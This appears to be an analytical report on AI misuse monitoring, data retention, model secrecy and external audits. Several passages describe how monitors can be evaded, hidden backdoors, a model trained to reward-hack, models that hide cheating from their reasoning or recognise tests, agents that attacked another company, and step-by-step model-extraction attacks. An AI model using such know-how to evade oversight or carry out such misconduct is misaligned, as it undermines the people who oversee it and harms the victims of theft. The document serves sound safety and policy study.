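| Who stores the conversations | Anthropic or a cloud company | The customer, or OpenAI in a version under development | The customer, if it chooses this option |
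| Who holds the encryption keys | Anthropic or the cloud company, though eligible customers can use their own | The customer | The customer, if it chooses this option |
| Who runs the detection | Anthropic or the cloud company | OpenAI | Anthropic or the cloud company |
| Who receives alerts | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer in full, OpenAI in brief | The customer |
| Who reviews them | Approved staff at Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer | The customer |
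| What the provider's staff can learn | The content of flagged conversations | The category and severity of a problem, plus anything the customer shares | No content |

The 30-day rule remains the default for Anthropic's most capable models, which as of November included Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. The rule has become less intrusive on Bedrock since June, as Amazon now stores the data and reviews flagged conversations itself. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that Amazon doesn't share those conversations with the models' developers.

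EFS changes who keeps the data. As The Stack points out, customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, which Anthropic obscured by describing the privacy as the same as under ZDR. A law firm that deletes every conversation immediately has more privacy than one that keeps a month of them in its own cloud account, where a hacker might steal them or a court might order the firm to hand them over.

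Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successors with ordinary ZDR until EFS was ready. On Bedrock, this exemption runs until 31 December 2026. Anthropic has therefore gone several months without the detection it called essential in August, at least for some customers. It limited the exemption to customers' own internal business applications, kept its checks on single requests, and reserved the right to withdraw the exemption. These limits make the decision easier to defend, because an established bank's employees are less likely to plan an attack than an anonymous new customer. They also suggest that knowing who the customer is can partly replace storing what the customer wrote.

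### What the provider's software can still see

A detector needs readable text, or something computed from it, to find suspicious patterns. Customer-held keys protect stored conversations from the provider's staff, but the provider's detection software still needs access to the content. The protection therefore depends on what that software does with the content and what it sends back.

OpenAI planned to start rolling out its system and publish a technical white paper in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that until the paper appeared, outsiders could not check the claim that the system finds patterns without anyone at OpenAI reading conversations. The August announcement doesn't explain what prevents an employee from changing the software to send back more than a category and a severity.

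Secure enclaves could help, because remote attestation lets a customer check which program is running before sending it any data. In the abstract for his talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who leads work on private infrastructure, argues that encryption, enclaves and attestation can offer stronger guarantees than a written policy. He lists software updates among the unsolved problems. Attackers change their methods, so a provider has to revise its detectors often, and every revision changes the fingerprint that customers check. Somebody then has to review the new version, but a detector that many people have inspected is easier to evade.

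### What if the customer is the suspect?

Sending alerts to the customer works well if the suspect is one of the customer's employees. Most large companies already watch for insiders who steal data or misuse systems, and they can look up who was logged in and ask that person what they were doing.

Alerting the customer works badly if the customer is the attacker. A front company would learn from the alert that it had been noticed, and could change its methods or delete its logs. OpenAI's design offers some protection, because OpenAI also receives a signal and can use it to decide whether to act against the customer. Anthropic describes EFS alerts as going directly to the customer, and its announcement doesn't mention a copy for Anthropic. If there is none, Anthropic is relying on its choice of customers and on its checks of single requests, which cannot catch an attack whose individual requests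 look harmless.

A provider could make deletion harder to hide by keeping a fingerprint of each conversation, like the commitments used in zero-knowledge proofs. It could then tell if a log was missing or altered, which would discourage tampering without giving anyone at the provider the right to read the logs. A customer could still refuse to hand over the logs, and the provider would then have to decide whether to close the account based only on the alert.

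### Stolen credentials

When a thief uses a company's login details, the company is a victim and has good reason to cooperate. It is also best placed to judge an alert about its account. Anthropic might notice that the account has begun running unfamiliar tasks at three in the morning, but only the company knows whether it has just hired a team in Singapore.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that under EFS, security teams at regulated firms will have to staff the alert queue themselves. A large bank can do this around the clock, but a small clinic may not see a weekend alert until Monday, and a thief with access to the clinic's cloud account could delete the alert before then.

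Splitting the logs between customers may also make it harder to spot attackers who use several victims' accounts. Anthropic's September threat report, which Pogorelec describes, covered an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. If such an attacker split the work evenly across ten customers' AI accounts, each customer would hold a tenth of the evidence. Under the 30-day rule, one provider could search all of it together. With customer-held logs, the detection system would have to compare something across customers to get the same result, and neither company's announcement explains whether its system does so. Secure computation could in principle find matching patterns in several customers' logs without combining them, but it would be slow for large amounts of text.

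### Appealing a false alarm

In the earlier example, 30 of the 40 flagged customers were innocent, so it matters that customers can appeal. For example, a security company that tests its clients' defences could easily look like an attacker.

Under the 30-day rule, a reviewer can open the conversation and see that the work was legitimate, but under OpenAI's system the reviewer sees only the disputed category and severity. Customers can choose to share the relevant conversations, but some aren't free to. A law firm may be unable to show OpenAI a client's confidential documents, even to prove that it was preparing the client's defence, and could lose access to the model as a result.

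EFS avoids part of this problem by letting the customer's own staff dismiss false alarms. Anthropic found that many customers wanted this because their employees already have clearance to read the material. But a company reviewing alerts about itself could also dismiss accurate ones. An independent reviewer, such as an outside lawyer whom both sides trust, could read disputed conversations and tell the provider only whether the alarm was justified. This would be expensive, so it probably makes sense only when a provider is about to cut off a customer.

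### Why suspected child abuse images are an exception

OpenAI and Amazon make an exception to ZDR for images that appear to show child sexual abuse. OpenAI keeps images its systems flag so that staff can review and report them. Amazon may store and review flagged images on Bedrock, only to determine whether they show abuse, and may report them to the authorities.

US law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. Providers must also preserve the contents of each report for a year, a period Congress extended from 90 days in 2024. A private contract can't cancel these duties. But the law doesn't require providers to search for such material, and a provider that never looked would have nothing to report, so the strict legal conflict with ZDR begins only once the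 provider finds something.

Leaving these images with the customer would not be a good solution either, because possessing them is generally a crime and the customer may have made or uploaded them. A single image can be enough to establish an offence, so the provider can check each image when it arrives and doesn't need a record of what else the customer has sent.

Human review matters because mistakes can do serious harm. In 2022 the New York Times reported on a father who had photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, and Google reported him and closed his account. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account. People had reviewed the image and still got it wrong because they didn't know about the medical appointment.

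### Studying millions of conversations without reading them

Zero data retention (ZDR) is an option for businesses. OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer services keep conversations for at least some time, so the providers have the records they need to detect misuse. The dispute there is over who may read the conversations and what those readers may do next.

One approach is to let software read everything and show people only summaries of large groups. Anthropic built an early system of this kind, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in *Clio* (2024). It works in four steps:

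1. A language model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out details that could identify anyone.
2. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers and groups those that are close together.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations.
4. A model checks the descriptions for private information, and analysts browse what remains.

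Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on almost 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. It also helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. None of the individual conversations broke the rules, and only the pattern across accounts revealed the network. Anthropic excluded customers with zero-retention agreements from this analysis, so it could not have found the same network among them.

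Other companies have adopted similar methods. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI and academic economists used automated classifiers to sort a large sample of messages by topic and purpose, without any researcher reading them.

Clio's safeguards are sensible precautions, but they don't provide a mathematical guarantee of privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes an attack in which someone plants conversations that resemble a target's so that Clio groups them together. The attacker's accounts help the group reach the minimum size, and its description may then reveal what the target wrote. In tests with artificial medical conversations, an attacker who knew a person's basic demographics and one symptom could extract their medical history 39% of the time. Minimum group sizes have a similar weakness in fairness audits.

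*Urania* (2025), by researchers at Google, describes a system that does offer a guarantee, because it builds its summaries with differential privacy. That protection also limits what such a tool can detect. If it satisfies ε-differential privacy for each user, then for any single attacker

hit rate ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate

At ε = 0.5, the tool is at most 1.65 times as likely to report an attack when the attacker is present as when they are absent, which makes it almost useless for catching one person. For a network of 20 accounts, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the guarantee still allows the tool to detect the network. Differentially private summaries can show a provider that a new kind of spam is spreading, but to stop a lone attacker, a person or a program has to look at that attacker's conversations.

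### When should a provider call the police?

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user in Canada who had been describing scenes of gun violence. The Wall Street Journal later reported that about a dozen employees discussed the case and that some wanted to alert the police. OpenAI closed the account but didn't contact the police, because it saw no credible or imminent plan to hurt anyone. On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school.

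OpenAI had published its policy on such cases in August 2025, in *Helping people when they need it most*. When its systems detected that a user was planning to harm others, a small team would review the conversations and might refer the case to the police if it found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI would not refer people at risk of harming themselves, to respect their privacy.

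After the shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that a user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time for reviewers to consider a threat imminent. OpenAI also set up a direct contact with the Canadian police, and said that under the new rules it would have reported the account it closed in June. It had meanwhile discovered that the shooter had opened a second account after losing the first. To enforce a ban, a provider has to keep enough information about the banned person to recognise them when they return.

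The case for a lower reporting threshold is fairly clear. OpenAI had the conversations, its software had flagged the right person, and trained staff had read the material eight months before the attack. Nobody can know whether the police would have prevented the shooting, but they could have combined a report with whatever else they knew about the user, which OpenAI could not do.

Detecting misuse is difficult because people who write about violence rarely go on to commit it. Suppose a service has a billion users, of whom 100 are planning an attack, and its detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one in 10,000 other users. It would flag 90 attackers and about 100,000 other people. Human reviewers can dismiss many of the false alarms, such as obvious fiction, but they can judge only from the text. A mistaken report can bring armed police to the home of a novelist or a teenager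 in distress, and people who fear being reported may stop talking to anyone about violent thoughts.

A well-known failure to report is also a poor guide to where the threshold should be. The public knows about the Tumbler Ridge account because of what its owner did, but not about similar accounts whose owners never hurt anybody. OpenAI could publish how many cases it refers to the police and how many of them the police consider serious after investigating. Without those figures, it is hard to say whether the new threshold is too low or still too high.

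If an employee of a business with ZDR wrote what the Tumbler Ridge shooter wrote, Private Safety Processing might alert OpenAI to severe violent content. But OpenAI could not read the conversation to decide whether to call the police. That decision would fall to the employer, who would know the employee but might have no experience with such cases.

### The earlier fight over encrypted messages

Governments and technology companies had a similar argument about private messages and photos years before chatbots became popular. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so the company that carries it can't check it for illegal material. Client-side scanning avoids this problem by having the user's own phone check the material before encrypting it and report any match.

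Apple announced an unusually careful version in August 2021, for photos that users were about to upload to its iCloud storage service. The phone would turn each photo into a short code that stays the same after small changes such as resizing, and compare it with a list of codes for known abuse images from NCMEC and similar organisations. The comparison would be encrypted, so the phone's owner couldn't read the list and Apple would learn nothing about photos that didn't match. Apple would be able to open the matching photos only once an account had about 30 of them.

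That threshold relied on a form of secret sharing. The key that unlocks the matching photos can be thought of as the value at zero of a polynomial of degree 29, and each match gives Apple one more point on the curve. With 29 points, every possible key still fits equally well. With 30, only one curve fits, so Apple can calculate the key. The server can therefore store evidence that it can't read until it has 30 matches. In principle, an AI provider could store suspicious requests the same way, although recognising a suspicious request is much harder than matching a photo against a list.

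Security experts objected anyway. In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 14 well-known computer scientists, argued that client-side scanning endangers everyone's privacy and security without reliably preventing crime. They gave several reasons:

- Whoever controls the list can add to it. A government could demand that a company search for political material as well, and users could not tell from the encrypted list.
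- The scanner runs on devices that criminals own, so they can study it and learn to alter images until it misses them. Others could make innocent images that trigger it.
- The phone would search everybody's private files, with no prior suspicion of anyone.

Within weeks of the announcement, researchers supported the second point by extracting Apple's image-coding software from its phones and producing different pictures to which it assigned the same code. Apple replied that, as further safeguards, it would use only codes that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied, have people check matches before reporting anyone, and refuse government demands to add other material. The critics doubted that a company could keep refusing the government of a country where it does business. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

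A messaging company can deliver a message without reading it, but an AI model has to process a prompt to answer it. A safety check on the prompt therefore doesn't break a promise that only the sender and recipient will have access. The check can also run on the provider's computers, where attackers can't take it apart as easily.

The objection about the list applies at least as strongly to AI. Apple's list would have contained codes for specific known images chosen by child-safety organisations, whereas an AI provider's detector looks for broad categories of behaviour that the provider chooses. Anthropic's system now searches for cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials, but a change to its instructions could make it search for union organising or criticism of a government. One advantage of sending every alert to the customer is that the customer might notice such a change,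 but users of a consumer chatbot don't receive these alerts.

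## How can outsiders inspect a model that must be kept secret?

Users of a consumer chatbot can't tell whether its model is safe or what its provider's detectors look for. An outside inspector could find out for them, but the best evidence is often in the model's weights, its unedited reasoning and the developer's internal records, which developers keep secret. Their reasons are partly commercial, but secrecy is also a safety measure, because anyone who copies a powerful model's weights can train away its safeguards.

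### What questioning a model can miss

For years most outside inspectors had only black-box access, so they could give a model inputs and read its outputs but not look inside it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that inspectors need more. White-box access lets them examine the weights and the activations (the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it runs), and retrain the model to see what changes. Outside-the-box access, as the paper calls it, covers the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

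Black-box testing can miss rare failures. If a model fails on a fraction p of prompts, the chance that n random prompts all get safe replies is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A model that fails on three prompts in a million therefore has about a 5% chance of passing a million random tests. At that rate, a service that handles a billion requests a day would fail about 3,000 times a day.

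Inspectors look for prompts that expose a model's weak spots, and white-box access makes the search much more efficient because it gives them gradients. A gradient shows how much the output would rise or fall if each number in the input increased slightly, so an inspector can adjust the input step by step towards a harmful output instead of guessing.

Some flaws are practically impossible to find by testing a model's answers. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest developer can add a secret backdoor to any classifier. The altered model gives the same answers as the original unless the input contains a valid digital signature, which only someone with the secret key can make. Finding an input on which the two models differ is as hard as forging a signature. An inspector who could read the program would notice the code that checks signatures, but Goldwasser and colleagues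 also built a backdoor, for one simple kind of model, that stays hidden even from someone with full white-box access.

In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting known errors in the software that scores answers during training. They then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found the objective within three days. The fourth could only question the model, and failed. The successful teams relied heavily on searching the training data, so the result supports outside-the-box access at least as much as white-box access.

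Retraining can reveal abilities that a model seems to have lost. Zora Che, Casper and colleagues studied methods meant to make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge, and found that only 16 steps of further training could undo the best of them. A thief with the weights could retrain the model in the same way, so an inspector who isn't allowed to retrain it can't tell how dangerous a theft would be.

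*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box testing as the minimum for an informative audit. This testing works on any type of model, carries fewer risks than stronger access, and gives evidence of how the system would behave in practice. That evidence is weaker now that models sometimes recognise a test. In 2025, when Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. That experiment required access to the model's activations, which black-box testing doesn't provide.

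The timing of an inspection also matters. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked a company that hosts AI models. That problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where it uses a model. Inspectors cannot learn about these procedures by examining the model's weights, however thoroughly they do it.

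### Why every copy of the weights is a risk

In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. They defined five levels of security, the lowest meant to stop amateurs and the highest to stop the most capable state agencies. Their advice included keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and reducing how many people have access. Sending a copy to an auditor puts the weights on another system and gives more people access.

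If each organisation that holds the weights has an independent 1% chance per year of having them stolen, the risk of at least one theft over five years is about 5% with one holder. With ten holders, it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Nobody can recall stolen weights, so one careless holder can permanently expose the model even if the other nine are careful.

Evaluators are attractive targets because they work with several developers. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, but the incidents would have been much more worrying if it had been storing a developer's weights.

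Developers have tightened their own security. Since May 2025 Anthropic has required two people to authorise access to the weights of its most capable models, and has limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The limit slows theft because the weights are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and a thief limited to one megabyte a second would need 23 days to copy it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists weight security among the safeguards against misbehaviour by the company's own models.

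Developers may have to protect a model's weights while letting inspectors examine it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits its signatories to both. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis they like on a model but can't copy its parameters. The conflict between secrecy and inspection is therefore practical rather than fundamental, provided that the results of the analyses don't reveal the weights.

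### How explanations leak

For the simplest models, one result gives away everything. Suppose the car-loan bank scores applicants with a secret linear formula,

f(x) = w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

where x lists d facts about the applicant and w lists the weight of each. An applicant asks why her score was low. A natural explanation is the gradient, which shows how much the score would change if each fact changed by one unit. But the gradient of w · x is

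∇f(x) = w

The explanation reveals the entire model. If the bank tells her that every $10,000 of income adds three points, every missed payment takes off two, and how much everything else it considers counts, she can calculate anyone's score. A rival who gets explanations needs only one query to learn all d weights, rather than the d scores it would need without them.

Larger models leak more slowly. In 2019 Smitha Milli and colleagues studied neural networks with one hidden layer of h units:

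f(x) = w₁ max(0, a₁ · x) + … + w_h max(0, a_h · x)

Each unit is off when aᵢ · x is negative and on when it is positive. As long as no unit switches, the gradient stays the same, because it is the sum of wᵢaᵢ over the units that are on. An attacker can use this as follows:

1. Choose a random line through the space of inputs and ask for the gradient at two distant points on it.
2. If the gradients differ, at least one unit switches between the points. Ask for the gradient at the midpoint, and keep halving the intervals until each contains only one switch.
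3. Subtract the gradient on one side of the switch from the gradient on the other. The difference is wᵢaᵢ, apart from its sign, which further queries can settle.

The number of queries grows roughly as h log h, regardless of how many facts the model takes as input. Milli and colleagues also tried practical versions of the attack, which needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than attacks using only predictions.

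Explanations can expose the training data too. Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick showed in 2021 that gradient-based explanations help an attacker tell whether a person's record was in the data. Models' predictions tend to be more certain for records they were trained on, so small changes to those records have less effect on the output, and the numbers in the explanation vary less. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, learning that someone's record was in the data would reveal their diagnosis.

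Language models leak through similar mathematics, even without explanations. To choose its next token, a model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. The last step multiplies a list of d internal numbers, h(x), by a fixed matrix W:

scores(x) = W h(x)

The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens while d is only a few thousand, so the possible lists of scores fill only a d-dimensional slice of a much larger space. An attacker who collects more than d lists can find d by counting how many are independent, and can reconstruct W up to a change of coordinates. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did this to two of OpenAI's older models for under $20, finding that d was 1,024 for one and 2,048 for the other. They estimated that recovering the same layer of the much larger GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then restricted the features the attack relied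 on, which honest researchers had also been using.

This attack recovers only one layer. Activations reveal much more about what the user typed. In 2025 Giorgos Nikolaou and colleagues proved that, in standard language models, different prompts almost always produce different activations, and they built an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from them. An inspector who receives the activations from a customer's conversation has effectively received the conversation. A provider that promised zero data retention would break the spirit of that promise by saving activations for a later audit.

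### Why developers hide a model's reasoning

Many models write out long reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. This can show an inspector that a model has recognised a test or is planning to cheat. Most leading developers show users only a summary written by another model, and the summary may leave out this evidence.

When OpenAI introduced its first such model in September 2024, it gave several reasons for hiding the raw text, including user experience and competitive advantage. It also wanted to use the reasoning for monitoring. OpenAI argued that this requires leaving the reasoning unrestricted, which means some of it would be unsuitable for customers. If customers could read everything, OpenAI would be under pressure to train the model to write more acceptable thoughts. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI later tested this kind of training by penalising a model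 for writing about cheating, and the model learned to cheat without mentioning it. Hiding the reasoning from the public may therefore help keep it useful as evidence for those who can still see it.

The commercial worry is distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Reasoning is especially good training material because it shows each step as well as the final answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a 32-billion-parameter model on the reasoning of its much larger R1 model. The smaller model solved 73% of the problems in a hard American mathematics competition, compared with 47% when DeepSeek instead trained the same base model by trial and error. A team that included Stanford researchers needed only 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model to roughly double another model's score on the same competition. A developer that wants to keep rivals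 from copying its model therefore can't safely publish even a modest sample of the model's best reasoning.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The same month, Google described a campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its reasoning. Anthropic identified the companies partly from network addresses and account records, which outsiders can't examine. The accusations are plausible, but the public has to trust Anthropic and Google about who was responsible.

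Hiding the reasoning doesn't stop this kind of copying. According to Anthropic, some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This reconstruction may be good enough to train on, though it isn't the original reasoning. Outside safety researchers can't rely on it, because they need to know what the model wrote while working on the problem.

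Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, called hiding their reasoning a step backwards for people who build software on them, because they can't see how a model handled their prompt. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by about 40 researchers, including several from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describes written reasoning as a valuable but fragile source of evidence. Changes in training could make it less informative, and outsiders who see only summaries would find it hard to tell. They can study models whose reasoning is public, such as R1, but their findings may not apply to models whose reasoning is secret.

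An inspector also can't learn everything from the raw text. In another 2025 study, Anthropic added hints to questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only about a quarter of the time.

Developers increasingly deal with this conflict by showing the reasoning to a few chosen outsiders. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. This is a reasonable compromise, since METR isn't trying to build a rival model. But it excludes university researchers who lack an agreement with a developer, even if they have good ideas.

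### Bringing the test to the model

Outsiders can test a model without seeing its weights if the tests run in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor that can prove which program it is running. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes such a system and describes a prototype built for Meta's Llama 3.1 model. The developer supplies the weights and the auditor supplies the test questions, and neither can see the other's input. The enclave runs the test and releases a signed result tied to that exact model. Users can later check that the model answering them is the one that passed. The paper acknowledges that everyone still has to trust the hardware makers.

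OpenMined, a nonprofit led by Andrew Trask, tried a similar arrangement with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. The pilot used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and a public set of biology questions, so it tested the technical setup without putting real secrets at risk. Enclaves add little delay, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle to using larger models.

Enclaves suit fixed tests with short results. They suit investigations less well, because an inspector who finds an answer suspicious will follow it up with an unplanned question. Every answer the inspector reads has to leave the enclave, and approving each new program in advance would make the work very slow.

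Supervised access is a better way to let outsiders inspect a secret model. The inspector works on the developer's machines, through a remote connection or in a secure room, and the developer controls what leaves. Casper and colleagues propose combining technical controls and secure research environments with legal safeguards that already exist for audits in other industries. Limiting how much data the inspector can take away protects the weights very well. For example, one megabyte of notes is one two-millionth the size of a two-terabyte model.

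But such a limit does little to protect a developer's know-how. The width of GPT-3.5 Turbo's internal layers is a single number, and a new training trick may fit in a sentence. The inspector can also remember such details. No enclave or export limit can separate a safety finding from a trade secret if they are the same fact, such as that a particular training method has made a model deceptive. Somebody has to read the inspector's report and decide what to remove, and at present the developer usually does this.

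### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to bring independent evaluators into the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised such evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. These embedded evaluators, as they are called, can watch a model develop, ask staff about decisions and look for problems that the company hasn't thought to report.

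Shorter visits had already shown the value of letting outsiders in. A METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. In the autumn, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. According to METR, both exercises uncovered several new vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. Anthropic said it couldn't publish all of its safety evidence because some would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators would see the evidence and publish their conclusions. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).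 Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

OpenAI followed a month later, on 16 November, with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with a defined task. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed, according to the announcement as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

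Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms in more detail. The table compares those terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, with no end date announced | Six people for four months | A team approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
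| Access | "Employee-like", including internal tools | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected evaluations and many past transcripts |
| What the company may remove | Sensitive non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, plus all results on internal-only models |
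| What the evaluator may reveal about the limits | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions affected its conclusions | What access it asked for and what OpenAI refused |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It will examine at least one internal-only model, but it can't publish results about such models. This is a serious restriction, because developers often use their most capable models internally long before releasing them.

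Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) consider OpenAI's programme much weaker than what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors can't read employees' Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to staff. Apollo Research may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a problem in confidence is unlikely to accept OpenAI's involvement.

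Apollo Research also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, and a formal confirmation is stronger evidence than an anonymous remark. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Transluce plans a more complete assessment for early 2027.

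Both companies say this work has no settled standards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that nobody has settled how to pay for it either. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI, each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build up evaluation. That could pay for a lot of testing, but a firm with so much invested in the relationship may be reluctant to publish unfavorable results. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce will also report its working conditions against AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make it easier to compare evaluators' independence.

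Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit evaluators but could stop doing so. Anthropic likens METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank can't choose its examiners, decide which records they may see, or dismiss them.

### What a redacted audit tells the public

An outsider with private access can find flaws in a developer's safety argument and test the model independently, as METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about overall risk, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied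 only on the report's evidence, but other evidence, including its own tests of the model, led it to accept.

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against human intentions. METR's three reviewers read the internal version of Anthropic's risk report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

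The reviewers' best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Limited capability is a less reassuring reason, since Anthropic expects its next models to be more capable. The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Someone who read only Anthropic's public version could have agreed that the risk was low but been too confident in the monitoring.

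The public can read the reviewers' reasoning and see which way the secret examples shifted their judgment, but without the examples it can't judge how much weaker the monitoring is or whether the reviewers interpreted them fairly. The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, also had limited access. They relied only on the internal report, so they saw the examples Anthropic had chosen to include and couldn't look for worse ones.

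Anthropic could have vetoed this review, but to its credit, it didn't, and it made no redactions. But in general, a veto makes published reviews much less informative. If a developer blocked every unfavourable review, all the published ones would be favourable, however dangerous its models were. Readers can rule this out only if the developer gives up its veto, or if evaluators may at least announce when it is used.

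METR had much deeper access for its next assessment, which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but it could publish less of what it saw. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

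*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one known difference between the public and private versions of the August report. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3.

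The distinction matters because Anthropic has set an early warning threshold for the automation of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Redacting evidence of faster research is harder to judge than withholding instructions for a weapon. The details might help competitors speed up, which would be dangerous, but legislators would need them to decide whether to slow the companies down. A body that doesn't compete with Anthropic could read them safely. Transluce's full findings, for instance, will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee is independent of OpenAI's management but part of the OpenAI organisation, so its approval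 may not convince people who distrust the company.

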